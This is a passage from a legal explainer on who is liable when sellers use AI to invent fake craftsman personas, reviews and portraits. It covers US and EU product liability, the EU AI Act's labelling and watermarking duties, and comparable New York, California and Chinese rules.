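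The case also matters to companies that supply a model for someone else's app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's view that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it had "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I." That wording closely follows the usual test for a component supplier's liability for defects in the finished product. Google replied that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not designed or managed the app. A provider that only sells model access to a tool's operator does much less than Google allegedly did, but one that helped design a founder generator might meet the test.

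The ruling has limited authority. Conway decided only whether the case could go forward, and no appeals court reviewed her view because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope" or encourage enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry. Courts also disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims proceed over particular features of several platforms. Later suits against chatbot makers, such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, also concern deaths rather than lost money.

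### What would the defect be?

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in 2015. California allows either test, but under risk-utility it makes the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

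The chatbot's consumer is the seller, who got the story he expected. That doesn't necessarily defeat the buyer's claim, because Florida extends strict liability to bystanders whom a product foreseeably injures, and the cap buyer is a kind of bystander. But the court would still have to apply a test about danger to a product whose only effect was a bad bargain.

The risk-utility test at least sensibly focuses on what the provider should have built instead. A chatbot that refused to write about retiring craftsmen would also fail novelists and relatives of real cap makers. Refusing to write forty first-person reviews for a shop that has not opened would hardly affect honest users. Watermarking George's portrait would also be a small burden, but the buyer would have to show that somebody would have detected the watermark and warned them before the sale.

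The provider would also blame the seller. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as speeding, but courts are much more reluctant to hold them liable for a stranger's deliberate wrong. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), a man shot during a robbery sued the handgun's maker. Maryland's highest court held that a handgun is not defective just because criminals use it. It made an exception for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap and badly made guns that it thought had little use except in crime, but the legislature overturned this three years later. The main rule would help a general chatbot, but a founder generator looks more like the guns in the exception.

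### Why the cap buyer loses anyway

Even if a court accepted that the chatbot was a defective product, the economic loss rule would still block the claim. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer was not liable in negligence or strict liability for supertanker turbines that broke down and damaged only themselves, because a buyer can protect itself against a poor product through its contract. The case arose under maritime law, but most states follow a similar rule. Florida's Supreme Court has confined the rule to product liability, so a Florida buyer who recast a fraud claim as a product claim would make the claim subject to it.

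The cap buyer has an even weaker product liability claim than the shipping companies, since the cap works. Contract law covers the buyer's $45 loss. If the page called the cap handmade, the seller probably gave an express warranty, which is a promise about the goods. The buyer can enforce that promise against the seller without proving fraud, but not against the chatbot's provider, which promised the buyer nothing.

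### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could classify AI systems as products by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would do so. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would create a federal product liability claim for harm that an AI system causes. Hawley compared such a claim to suing the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

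A proposed federal bill would allow suits against AI developers on four grounds, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, even over harm that happened before the bill became law (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). The bill would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

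Even if the final law counted lost money as harm, the cap buyer would still have to prove a defect and show that the defect, not the seller's dishonesty, was the legally relevant cause of the loss. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill makes a company that deploys an AI system liable if it intentionally misuses the system. That may well describe the cap seller, who is already liable but whom the buyer still can't reach. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, but the bill was still in committee in June.

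States have passed AI laws much faster. Leake & Andersson count about 100 measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. One of them, a California statute in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not give the cap buyer a new claim.

### The European Union's new Directive

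The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), which replaces a law from 1985, defines software as a product. It covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them online, and it treats their developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so if a seller used a hobbyist's free image model, the buyer would have no manufacturer to sue.

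Under the Directive, an image model is a product, but information is not. The preamble gives the content of media files and e-books as examples of information, so the portrait of George is not a product either. This is nearly the same distinction that Conway drew.

The definition of a defect is a more basic problem for the cap buyer. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the preamble adds that fitness for use is irrelevant. A badly made cap is therefore not defective unless it is dangerous, and the same is true of a chatbot that writes a touching but false story. The preamble extends "reasonably foreseeable use" to some careless misuse, but elsewhere it refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude fraud.

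Article 6 then limits the kinds of damage for which anyone can claim:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

The preamble states that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses. A cap buyer whose distress became a diagnosed illness would have suffered a covered kind of damage, but would still have to prove a defect.

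### When the Directive applies

The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 law would continue to apply only to products sold before that date, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on the 9th. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

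For an AI model, the relevant date is its first supply in the EU. Until its developer substantially modifies it, a chatbot launched there in 2025 stays under the old law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An ordinary update is not necessarily a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a hazard, or increase or change the nature of an existing one.

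Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

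A buyer in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National judges have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to stretch an old definition of "product" to cover a chatbot. Once states legislate, they may not adopt stricter or weaker rules except where the Directive allows it. No state can use its product liability law to add compensation for the $60 paid for the cap.

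### What fault-based law offers instead

States can let the cap buyer recover the money under their ordinary fault law, which the Directive does not affect. France's civil code makes people liable for damage that their fault causes, and it does not exclude pure economic loss. Germany's general negligence provision protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not money alone. A German buyer can recover money from someone who commits fraud or intentionally helps with it, so a provider that knew nothing of the cap shop would not be liable. A French court could in principle hold the same provider liable for carelessness, if the buyer proved what a careful provider would have done and that this would have prevented the sale.

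The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims of this kind easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include a chatbot writing adverts. If a claimant proved a company's fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output, provided this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

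Unlike product liability, the proposal covered any damage that national law compensates, so a French buyer could have used it to recover lost money. It would have done little for the cap buyer, who would have had to identify the model and prove that its provider was at fault. It created no new duty to prevent fraud. Its preamble also excluded cases in which an AI system only informs a person who then causes the harm. A provider would have argued that this exclusion applied because the seller read George's story and chose to publish it. The buyer could have answered that the AI's own words reached and deceived them. That seems the better argument, but a court would have had to decide.

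Some politicians want the proposal back. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, spoke to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps it left, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. When Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for AI that injures people but does not help the cap buyer, because the law that makes a charger's manufacturer pay for a fire would not make it pay for a charger that was merely overpriced.

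### A charger that burns down a kitchen

Suppose the cap seller switches to phone chargers and replaces George with Martin, a retired electrician who supposedly tests each one. A buyer pays $25 for a charger that later overheats and burns down the kitchen. The fire causes $40,000 of damage but injures nobody.

The charger damaged something other than itself, so the economic loss rule does not block an American claim for the kitchen, and the EU Directive covers it as damage to property. The buyer does not have to prove that Martin was invented. In the EU, a charger catching fire in normal use is probably an "obvious malfunction", so a court would presume that the charger was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property claims.

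In the United States, the buyer can sue the charger's manufacturer and, in most states, any business that sold it, including a dropshipper who never touched it. The manufacturer and seller may both be in China, and the shop may have closed. If the buyer used a marketplace, the result depends on the state. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded, because it had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. A year earlier, in *Erie Insurance v. Amazon*, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law held that Amazon was not liable for a headlamp that set fire to a house, because Amazon had never owned the lamp. A store builder has a stronger defence than Amazon because it usually neither stores nor ships the goods.

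The EU Directive gives the buyer more parties to sue. According to the German government's bill, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*, it does so because many products come from manufacturers outside the EU. A company that puts its own name on the charger counts as its manufacturer, so the business behind the shop would be liable if it sold chargers branded "Martin's". Any importer is liable too. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, liability passes to a fulfilment company, meaning one that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. This covers a firm that keeps the chargers in a Dutch warehouse, but not the postal service that carries a single parcel from Guangzhou to the buyer's door, which is how ghost stores often deliver.

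Distributors are liable only if they fail, within a month of the buyer's request, to name a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier. The same rule covers an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, supplied the charger. A convincing synthetic persona makes this harder to show, because a buyer who believes Martin is the seller does not think the marketplace supplied the charger. If none of these claims succeeds, the buyer may have to rely on home insurance, and the insurer can then pursue the same defendants.

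The buyer might also sue the provider of the model that invented Martin, arguing that nobody would have bought an unknown charger without him. That may be true, but the model contributed words and a face, and courts have refused to treat words as defective products even when people were badly hurt. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers of a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, but the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone-Verlag* (2021), where a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

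The AI-written text would be more useful against the seller. Under the Directive, a court judging whether the charger was defective considers how the seller presented it, so a claim that Martin had tested it for overnight use raises the safety that buyers could expect. A related American rule, section 402B of the same Restatement, makes a seller liable for physical harm if the buyer relied on a false public statement about the goods, even if the seller believed it.

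The model could be the defective product if it had helped to design the charger. In *Winter*, the court suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to yield the result for which it was designed. The Directive covers such software and the digital files that control manufacturing machines. If a factory had used an AI design tool that left out the part that cuts the current when a charger overheats, the tool's provider and the factory could both be liable for the damage to the kitchen, whether or not the provider's model had also invented Martin.

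## What do the EU AI Act and other labelling laws require?

Since August 2026, on the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, a seller who shows EU customers an AI-generated face like George's has had to tell them it is AI-generated. The company behind the image generator must also mark the picture so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Both duties come from Article 50, which, unlike fraud law, binds the AI company whether or not it knew what the seller was doing. The cap seller was already breaking older EU law.

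### What the seller already breaches

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 governs how businesses treat consumers. Its annex lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority does not have to show that they influenced anybody. A trader may not falsely claim to be about to close, or falsely state that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the buyer. An amendment that has applied since May 2022 added false consumer reviews, whether the trader submits them or pays someone else to. The list therefore covers George's closing-down notice and his forty reviews, as well as a countdown clock that restarts when it reaches zero.

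An invented craftsman like George is not on the list, so a regulator has to use the Directive's general ban on misleading actions, which covers false information about who the trader is and how the goods were made. The regulator must also show that the lie was likely to make the average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have. American law draws the same odd distinction, since the FTC's review rule covers the testimonials but the craftsman falls under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

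Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can claim compensation or, in some cases, a price reduction or the end of the contract. But they have to claim against the trader, whom the cap buyer can't find. In *RLvS* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Directive could not be used against a newspaper publisher that had printed other companies' sponsored articles without clearly marking them as adverts, because the publisher was not promoting its own products. A chatbot's provider would make the same argument, since it does not sell the caps its chatbot writes about.

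### Who has to mark and who has to label

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that generates images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, here the seller, to tell viewers when a picture, video or recording is a deep fake. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a seller cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark instead of a label, because people cannot see the mark.

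Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. That includes companies that offer a finished chatbot or image generator, and the operator of a founder generator. It does not include a company that supplies only the underlying model, though the Commission encourages such companies to build in marking. If a founder generator runs on another company's model, its operator may use the marks that the model's developer adds, but remains responsible if they are missing. The legal duty therefore falls on the company that offers the tool to the seller, although the model's developer is often better placed to do the marking.

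An ad platform that only carries the finished advert is neither provider nor deployer. If its own AI tool generated the advert, it is the provider of that tool and must mark the tool's output. The platform in *Bouck* would be a provider of its generative tools.

The Commission does not require a mark for grammar correction, translation or other AI editing that preserves the meaning. This exemption would cover a retirement story that the seller wrote and the chatbot only tidied up, but not one that the chatbot invented from four typed words.

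A different duty applies if "George" also answers customers' messages. Under Article 50(1), the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission says that an AI agent, a system that acts on someone's instructions, must also disclose the person it is acting for. That would probably be more useful to a cap buyer, who needs the seller's name to make a claim.

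Being in Guangzhou does not exempt the seller. The Commission considers a foreign deployer subject to Article 50(4) if it posts a deep fake on the globally accessible internet, and Reed Smith (2026) notes that this makes the duty hard to avoid without blocking visitors from the EU. But a seller who hires an advertising agency and has no say in whether or how it uses AI is not a deployer, and the agency has to add the label instead.

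### Does George resemble an existing person?

Under the AI Act, a deep fake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". George easily meets the second of these quoted conditions, but it is less clear that he meets the first, because he resembles nobody in particular. If "existing" refers to identifiable people, Article 50(4) covers the adverts that copied Savita Subramanian's face but not the ones that invented a cap maker.

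The Commission rejects that reading. It says content need only resemble someone or something that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and it expressly counts realistic AI-generated personas as persons. It excludes impossible things, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. DLA Piper (2026) described the test as whether a reasonable viewer might think the content shows something that could be real. The final guidelines go further by requiring the seller to consider the whole foreseeable audience, including children, the elderly and people with little experience of AI, so an image that would fool only some of them may still be a deep fake.

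The Commission published the final guidelines on 20 July 2026, replacing an earlier draft. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's reading, that anything plausible counts as "existing", seems likelier to prevail because Article 50 aims to reduce deception and fraud, and an invented face deceives a shopper as well as a copied one does. There is still a respectable argument against it. On that reading, the word "existing" adds almost nothing, because the requirement that the content falsely appear authentic already excludes most implausible subjects, such as dragons. The Commission also says that resemblance depends on an objective comparison between the content and the subject it simulates, and for George there is no such subject.

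A generated shopfront is a little easier to classify. The Commission counts buildings as objects, realistic locations as places and realistic scenes as events, so a generated picture of a couple laying out lamps on a New York sidewalk qualifies as a deepfake even if no such boutique existed there.

Whether a generated or edited product image counts as a deep fake depends on whether it misleads viewers about the product. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include an advert image that makes a product look more appealing or of better quality than it is. A picture of a real car against a generated background is not a deep fake, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the car. A generated picture of a tweed cap used to sell a polyester one therefore needs a label. A real photograph of a factory-made cap on a generated workbench is a closer call. Generated scenery is usually harmless, but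 a bench covered with half-sewn caps could mislead buyers into thinking theirs was made by hand.

The Act allows a discreet form of disclosure for evidently artistic, creative or fictional works, so that a label doesn't spoil a film, for example. Adverts can seldom use it. The Commission specifically rules it out for a synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product and for simulated shoppers in a teleshopping video, both of which closely resemble George.

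The rules help buyers least with text. The deployer has to label AI-written text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include adverts and product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. George's life story, his farewell letter and his reviews can all appear without a label. Even if his portrait were labelled as AI-generated, the biography that makes $60 look like a bargain would not have to be.

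The Commission states that misleading advertising remains illegal even if the deployer discloses the AI. A seller who labels the portrait but keeps the false closing-down notice complies with Article 50(4) but still breaches the 2005 Directive.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but does not prescribe a method. For a method, companies can turn to the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by six independent experts and published on 10 June.

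Providers that sign the Code must normally put at least two marks on images, video and audio. One is digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file stating that AI made or altered the content, with a signature that reveals tampering. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, believes that only C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, meets the Code's description of this metadata. The other mark is an imperceptible watermark, a signal within the picture or sound that is difficult to separate from it.

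Plain text cannot carry metadata, so signatories need only watermark it, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Text watermarks usually favour some words slightly over others, in a pattern that software can detect if the passage is long enough. A 300-word biography of George would need a watermark, but a 40-word review would not. If the seller asks for forty reviews at once, the chatbot's answer is long enough to watermark, but each review is too short to test reliably once the seller posts it separately.

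Signatories also have to provide a free detector, which must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. They may limit text watermark detection to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable. A suspicious cap buyer could therefore check George's portrait, but perhaps not his biography. The buyer may also have to try several companies' detectors. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a signal in the content that points to the right one.

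The Code's section for deployers offers three EU icons, one for fully AI-generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and one for cases where the viewer can open a further explanation. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons more readily when they had a written label. Deployers may use an equivalent label, but viewers must be able to recognise it at first exposure without clicking. A note at the bottom of the page, like the one that revealed that Nola Rene's photographs showed models, would not be enough.

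According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code of practice by 18 November 2026, 103 as providers and 219 as deployers, with some signing as both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Amazon, Midjourney, Stability AI and Shopify are not on the list. Google is the only signatory among the companies whose tools went into Harry Chang's supplement video, although *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names ElevenLabs among the companies Google works with on marking. The deployers include Bulgari, Lufthansa and several advertising agencies, which are not the companies most likely to invent a merchant.

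A company that hasn't signed the Code is not breaking the law, since the duty comes from the Act, but signing makes dealing with regulators easier. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission found on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers the obligations, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the finding the next day. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may treat keeping them as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that haven't signed have to show by other means that they comply. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns them to expect more requests for information, and suggests that they may need to compare their own measures with the Code's.

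The finding does not make signing conclusive proof of compliance. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that there are no common benchmarks yet, so providers will at first test their marks with their own methods. As a result, the earliest evidence that a watermark works will often come from its own provider.

### Dates, fines and enforcers

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking output, so the duty took effect only on that date for most well-known chatbots and image generators. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers on 1 December that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced from the next day. Anthropic had started in August, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output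 worldwide*, reports that it did so for users everywhere. An American cap buyer may therefore benefit from a European rule. Experts cited by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reject some users' complaint that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

Sellers had no extra time to start labelling, but deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 are exempt, so a portrait of George from July can stay unlabelled for as long as the shop uses it. The rule is less clear for a portrait generated in July but first published in September. In its answers to companies considering signing the Code, the European Commission exempted content that was "generated and already made available" before the deadline. The final guidelines mention only the date of generation, which would let a seller generate portraits before the deadline and publish them later without labels.

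Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (The maximum is €35 million for AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which the EU banned on 2 December, according to Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.) For small and medium-sized companies, the Article 50 limit is whichever figure is lower, so a cap shop with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000. Fines under the 2005 Directive can be far higher. When authorities in several countries act together against a trader, the maximum fine each can impose must be at least 4% of turnover, or at least €2 million if the authority has no information about the turnover, as is often the case with a ghost store.

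Each member state's market surveillance authorities enforce the labelling duty against sellers. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. Anyone can complain to an authority. The Act gives a buyer no right to compensation, although consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches. German law lets people recover lost money from someone who broke a statute meant to protect them. Whether Article 50 is such a statute is unsettled, and a cap buyer would still have to prove that a marked portrait would have prevented the sale.

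There has been little enforcement so far. Garina expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the duties, and several key concepts, including the line between a deep fake and ordinary editing, leave them a lot of discretion.

### If the seller does not label

A seller who has invented a craftsman will not put an "AI" icon on the craftsman's portrait. The labelling duty therefore mostly affects honest businesses, and it adds a small fine for the cap seller, who is already committing other offences. The provider's mark matters more because it doesn't depend on the seller's cooperation.

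The marking has to survive what the seller does next. A screenshot of George's portrait is a new file without the original metadata, and websites often discard metadata when they resize an upload. The digital signature can show that someone altered the metadata, but not that someone deleted it. Providers design watermarks to withstand cropping and compression, but their durability varies with the method and with how hard someone tries to remove them. Signatories must forbid users to strip the metadata, but that ban will not deter someone who is already committing fraud.

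The mark also helps only if somebody looks for it. The Act says that people must receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content, but for the provider's duty, the European Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens a detector. This duty therefore doesn't guarantee that a buyer will see a notice. Denny Svehla, who liked George's story enough to add a tip, would have had no reason to check.

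Marking would therefore protect ordinary shoppers mainly if ad platforms, store builders and browsers read the marks automatically and displayed the result, which Article 50 does not require them to do. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the Digital Services Act puts some further pressure on the largest platforms. Meta began labelling AI-generated content on its platforms in 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*) and has more recently released a demonstration tool for checking whether its own AI made an image. The tool would not help a shopper identify George's portrait as AI-generated if it came from any of a dozen other companies.

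The seller can also avoid marks by running an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not separate components such as models, so a developer that publishes only the model has no duty to mark. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that builds an AI system for its own use is a provider, so a seller who assembles a working image generator from free parts may be legally required to watermark the images of his own fake cap maker. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) listed open-weight models among four areas where an earlier draft of the Code needed strengthening. The final version encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, but anyone who controls the software can often switch the watermarking off. The final version also lets providers of open-source systems simply advise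 users, in the documentation, not to remove metadata.

### What a mark is still good for

Most people who set up shops like George's want something quick and cheap, and commercial tools are easier to use than a downloaded model. Chang used four commercial tools for one video. Some sellers will remove the marks, but people who leave an AI coding tool's notes in their shop's code are unlikely to be much more careful with pictures.

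A detector also works where an image search fails because there is no original photo of George to find. A positive result contradicts a page's claim that "this is George in his workshop", though it isn't evidence of fraud on its own. An ad platform could automatically check the result against the page before the advert runs.

Marks may help most after the sale, because a cap buyer who wants to sue has to identify the model. Under the Code, each provider's detector has to show whether content came from that provider's system, so a match identifies the company. The user can download the result as a digitally signed file with a timestamp and a code that ties it to the exact picture. A regulator can use the same file to show that the portrait is synthetic, without proving that no such cap maker exists.

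The mark does not identify who typed the prompt. The Commission stresses that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. The Code makes logging optional, limits it to the system's output and says there is no general commitment to keep prompts. The buyer may therefore be able to prove that a particular company's model generated the image of George but have no evidence of what the company knew.

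Marking George's portrait should help the provider defend a negligence case, because an expert code recommends that precaution, but it would not excuse the provider for ignoring a specific warning. Failing to mark the portrait breaches the Act even if the provider knew nothing about the shop.

Labels may make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because shoppers who get used to seeing "AI-generated" on synthetic faces may take the absence of a label as a sign that George is real. This is a serious worry while marking is patchy, and a reason to value marks more for the checks that platforms and investigators can run than as a warning to shoppers.

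### New York

A New York law aimed directly at figures like George took effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces or creates an advert must conspicuously disclose that it contains a "synthetic performer" if they have actual knowledge that it does. The law defines this as a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any identifiable real one. The EU's definition is almost the reverse, and covers George only if the word "existing" is read broadly.

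The four middle-aged men who recited the same script in the same garage are clearly synthetic performers, if the experts were right that AI made them. A still portrait like George's is more doubtful, because the law refers to a performance and he may just be standing there. The law does not cover audio adverts, written testimonials, or pictures of shops or products.

The knowledge requirement protects an advertiser who innocently bought a picture from an agency, but not a seller who generated the face. The law exempts the media that carry the advert and places no duty on the chatbot's provider. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is less than a successful ghost store would earn in a day. It is unclear whether the state has collected any penalties yet.

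### California

California regulates the AI company instead. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require a mark on George's story.

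Where technically feasible, California requires the hidden disclosure to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The EU's Code either makes these details optional or does not mention them. A Californian cap buyer could therefore identify the model from an intact file. Providers must also offer users a visible label, but including it is optional, and the cap seller will leave it out.

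A provider can be liable for missing marks without knowing about any fraud. If it licenses its system to another company and learns that the licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule would apply if the licensee ran a tool for generating founder portraits and advertised them as "clean", meaning unmarked. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. It is unclear whether they have brought a case.

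The 2025 amendment also addresses two gaps in the EU rules. From 1 January 2027, large social media, file-sharing, messaging and search services must detect standard provenance data and let users see it. Websites that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly provide one that omits the required disclosures, a rule that addresses open-weight models more directly than anything in Article 50. Neither duty covers a store builder, so George's shop could still show the portrait without a label.

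### China

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to nearly everyone who handles AI-generated content. Providers must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, including generated faces and voices, and embed a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so.

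The Chinese rules also require platforms that distribute content to check for the hidden label, whether or not the user has declared AI use. If a platform finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, the platform marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Article 50 leaves it to platforms whether to check for labels and tell viewers. A Chinese platform that found the label in George's portrait would have to tell the buyer, even if the seller objected.

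A provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but the user must first accept the duty to label it, and the provider must keep records of who received it for at least six months. Investigators could therefore use these records to look for the person who ordered George. The EU's Code avoids such records to protect privacy. A state could also use them to monitor people for reasons unrelated to fraud.

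Separate rules on live-stream selling, in force since February 2026, apply to shops that use AI-generated presenters. The stream's operator must label the presenter as AI-generated and keep reminding viewers of this throughout the broadcast. The operator is also responsible for what the presenter does. These duties apply without proof that anyone meant to deceive.

China has enforced its rules more visibly than the other jurisdictions. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported action against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI-generated content. It did not say how many of those accounts were selling anything.

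## What must marketplaces, store builders, ad platforms and payment firms do?

Marketplaces in the United States and the European Union usually have to find out who their sellers are and tell buyers. Companies that host a seller's own shop or carry its adverts have no general duty to do so. Most ghost stores are stand-alone shops that buyers reach through adverts, so the marketplace rules do not cover them.

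### Marketplaces in the United States

Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act mainly to stop people selling stolen and counterfeit goods anonymously. Since June 2023, an online marketplace has had to identify any third-party seller who makes at least 200 sales of new goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within twelve months. It must collect the seller's bank account, tax number and contact details within ten days, verify them within another ten, and suspend a seller who won't cooperate.

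If the seller takes $20,000 or more a year on that marketplace, buyers must also receive a name, a physical address and a way to get in touch. A seller charging $60 a cap would have to identify themselves to the marketplace after the 200th sale and to buyers after the 334th. The seller must also disclose whether another business supplied the goods, which covers most dropshipping.

The marketplace may wait until after the purchase to make these disclosures, putting them in the order confirmation and the buyer's account history. The name it gives can be the seller's trading name, so a buyer might see only "George's Caps" and not learn who runs it. The address is more useful, because one in Guangzhou would cast doubt on a story about a craftsman's local workshop, but a seller who works from home can ask the marketplace to show only the country and state. The Act doesn't require anyone to check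 that George is a real person.

The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act, and buyers cannot sue under it. The FTC's first case ended in September 2025, when Temu agreed to pay $2 million. The government alleged that Temu had not given shoppers a telephone line for reporting suspicious sellers and had omitted required seller information from game-like parts of its service. The maximum civil penalty for 38 violations would be more than $2 million.

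### Marketplaces in the European Union

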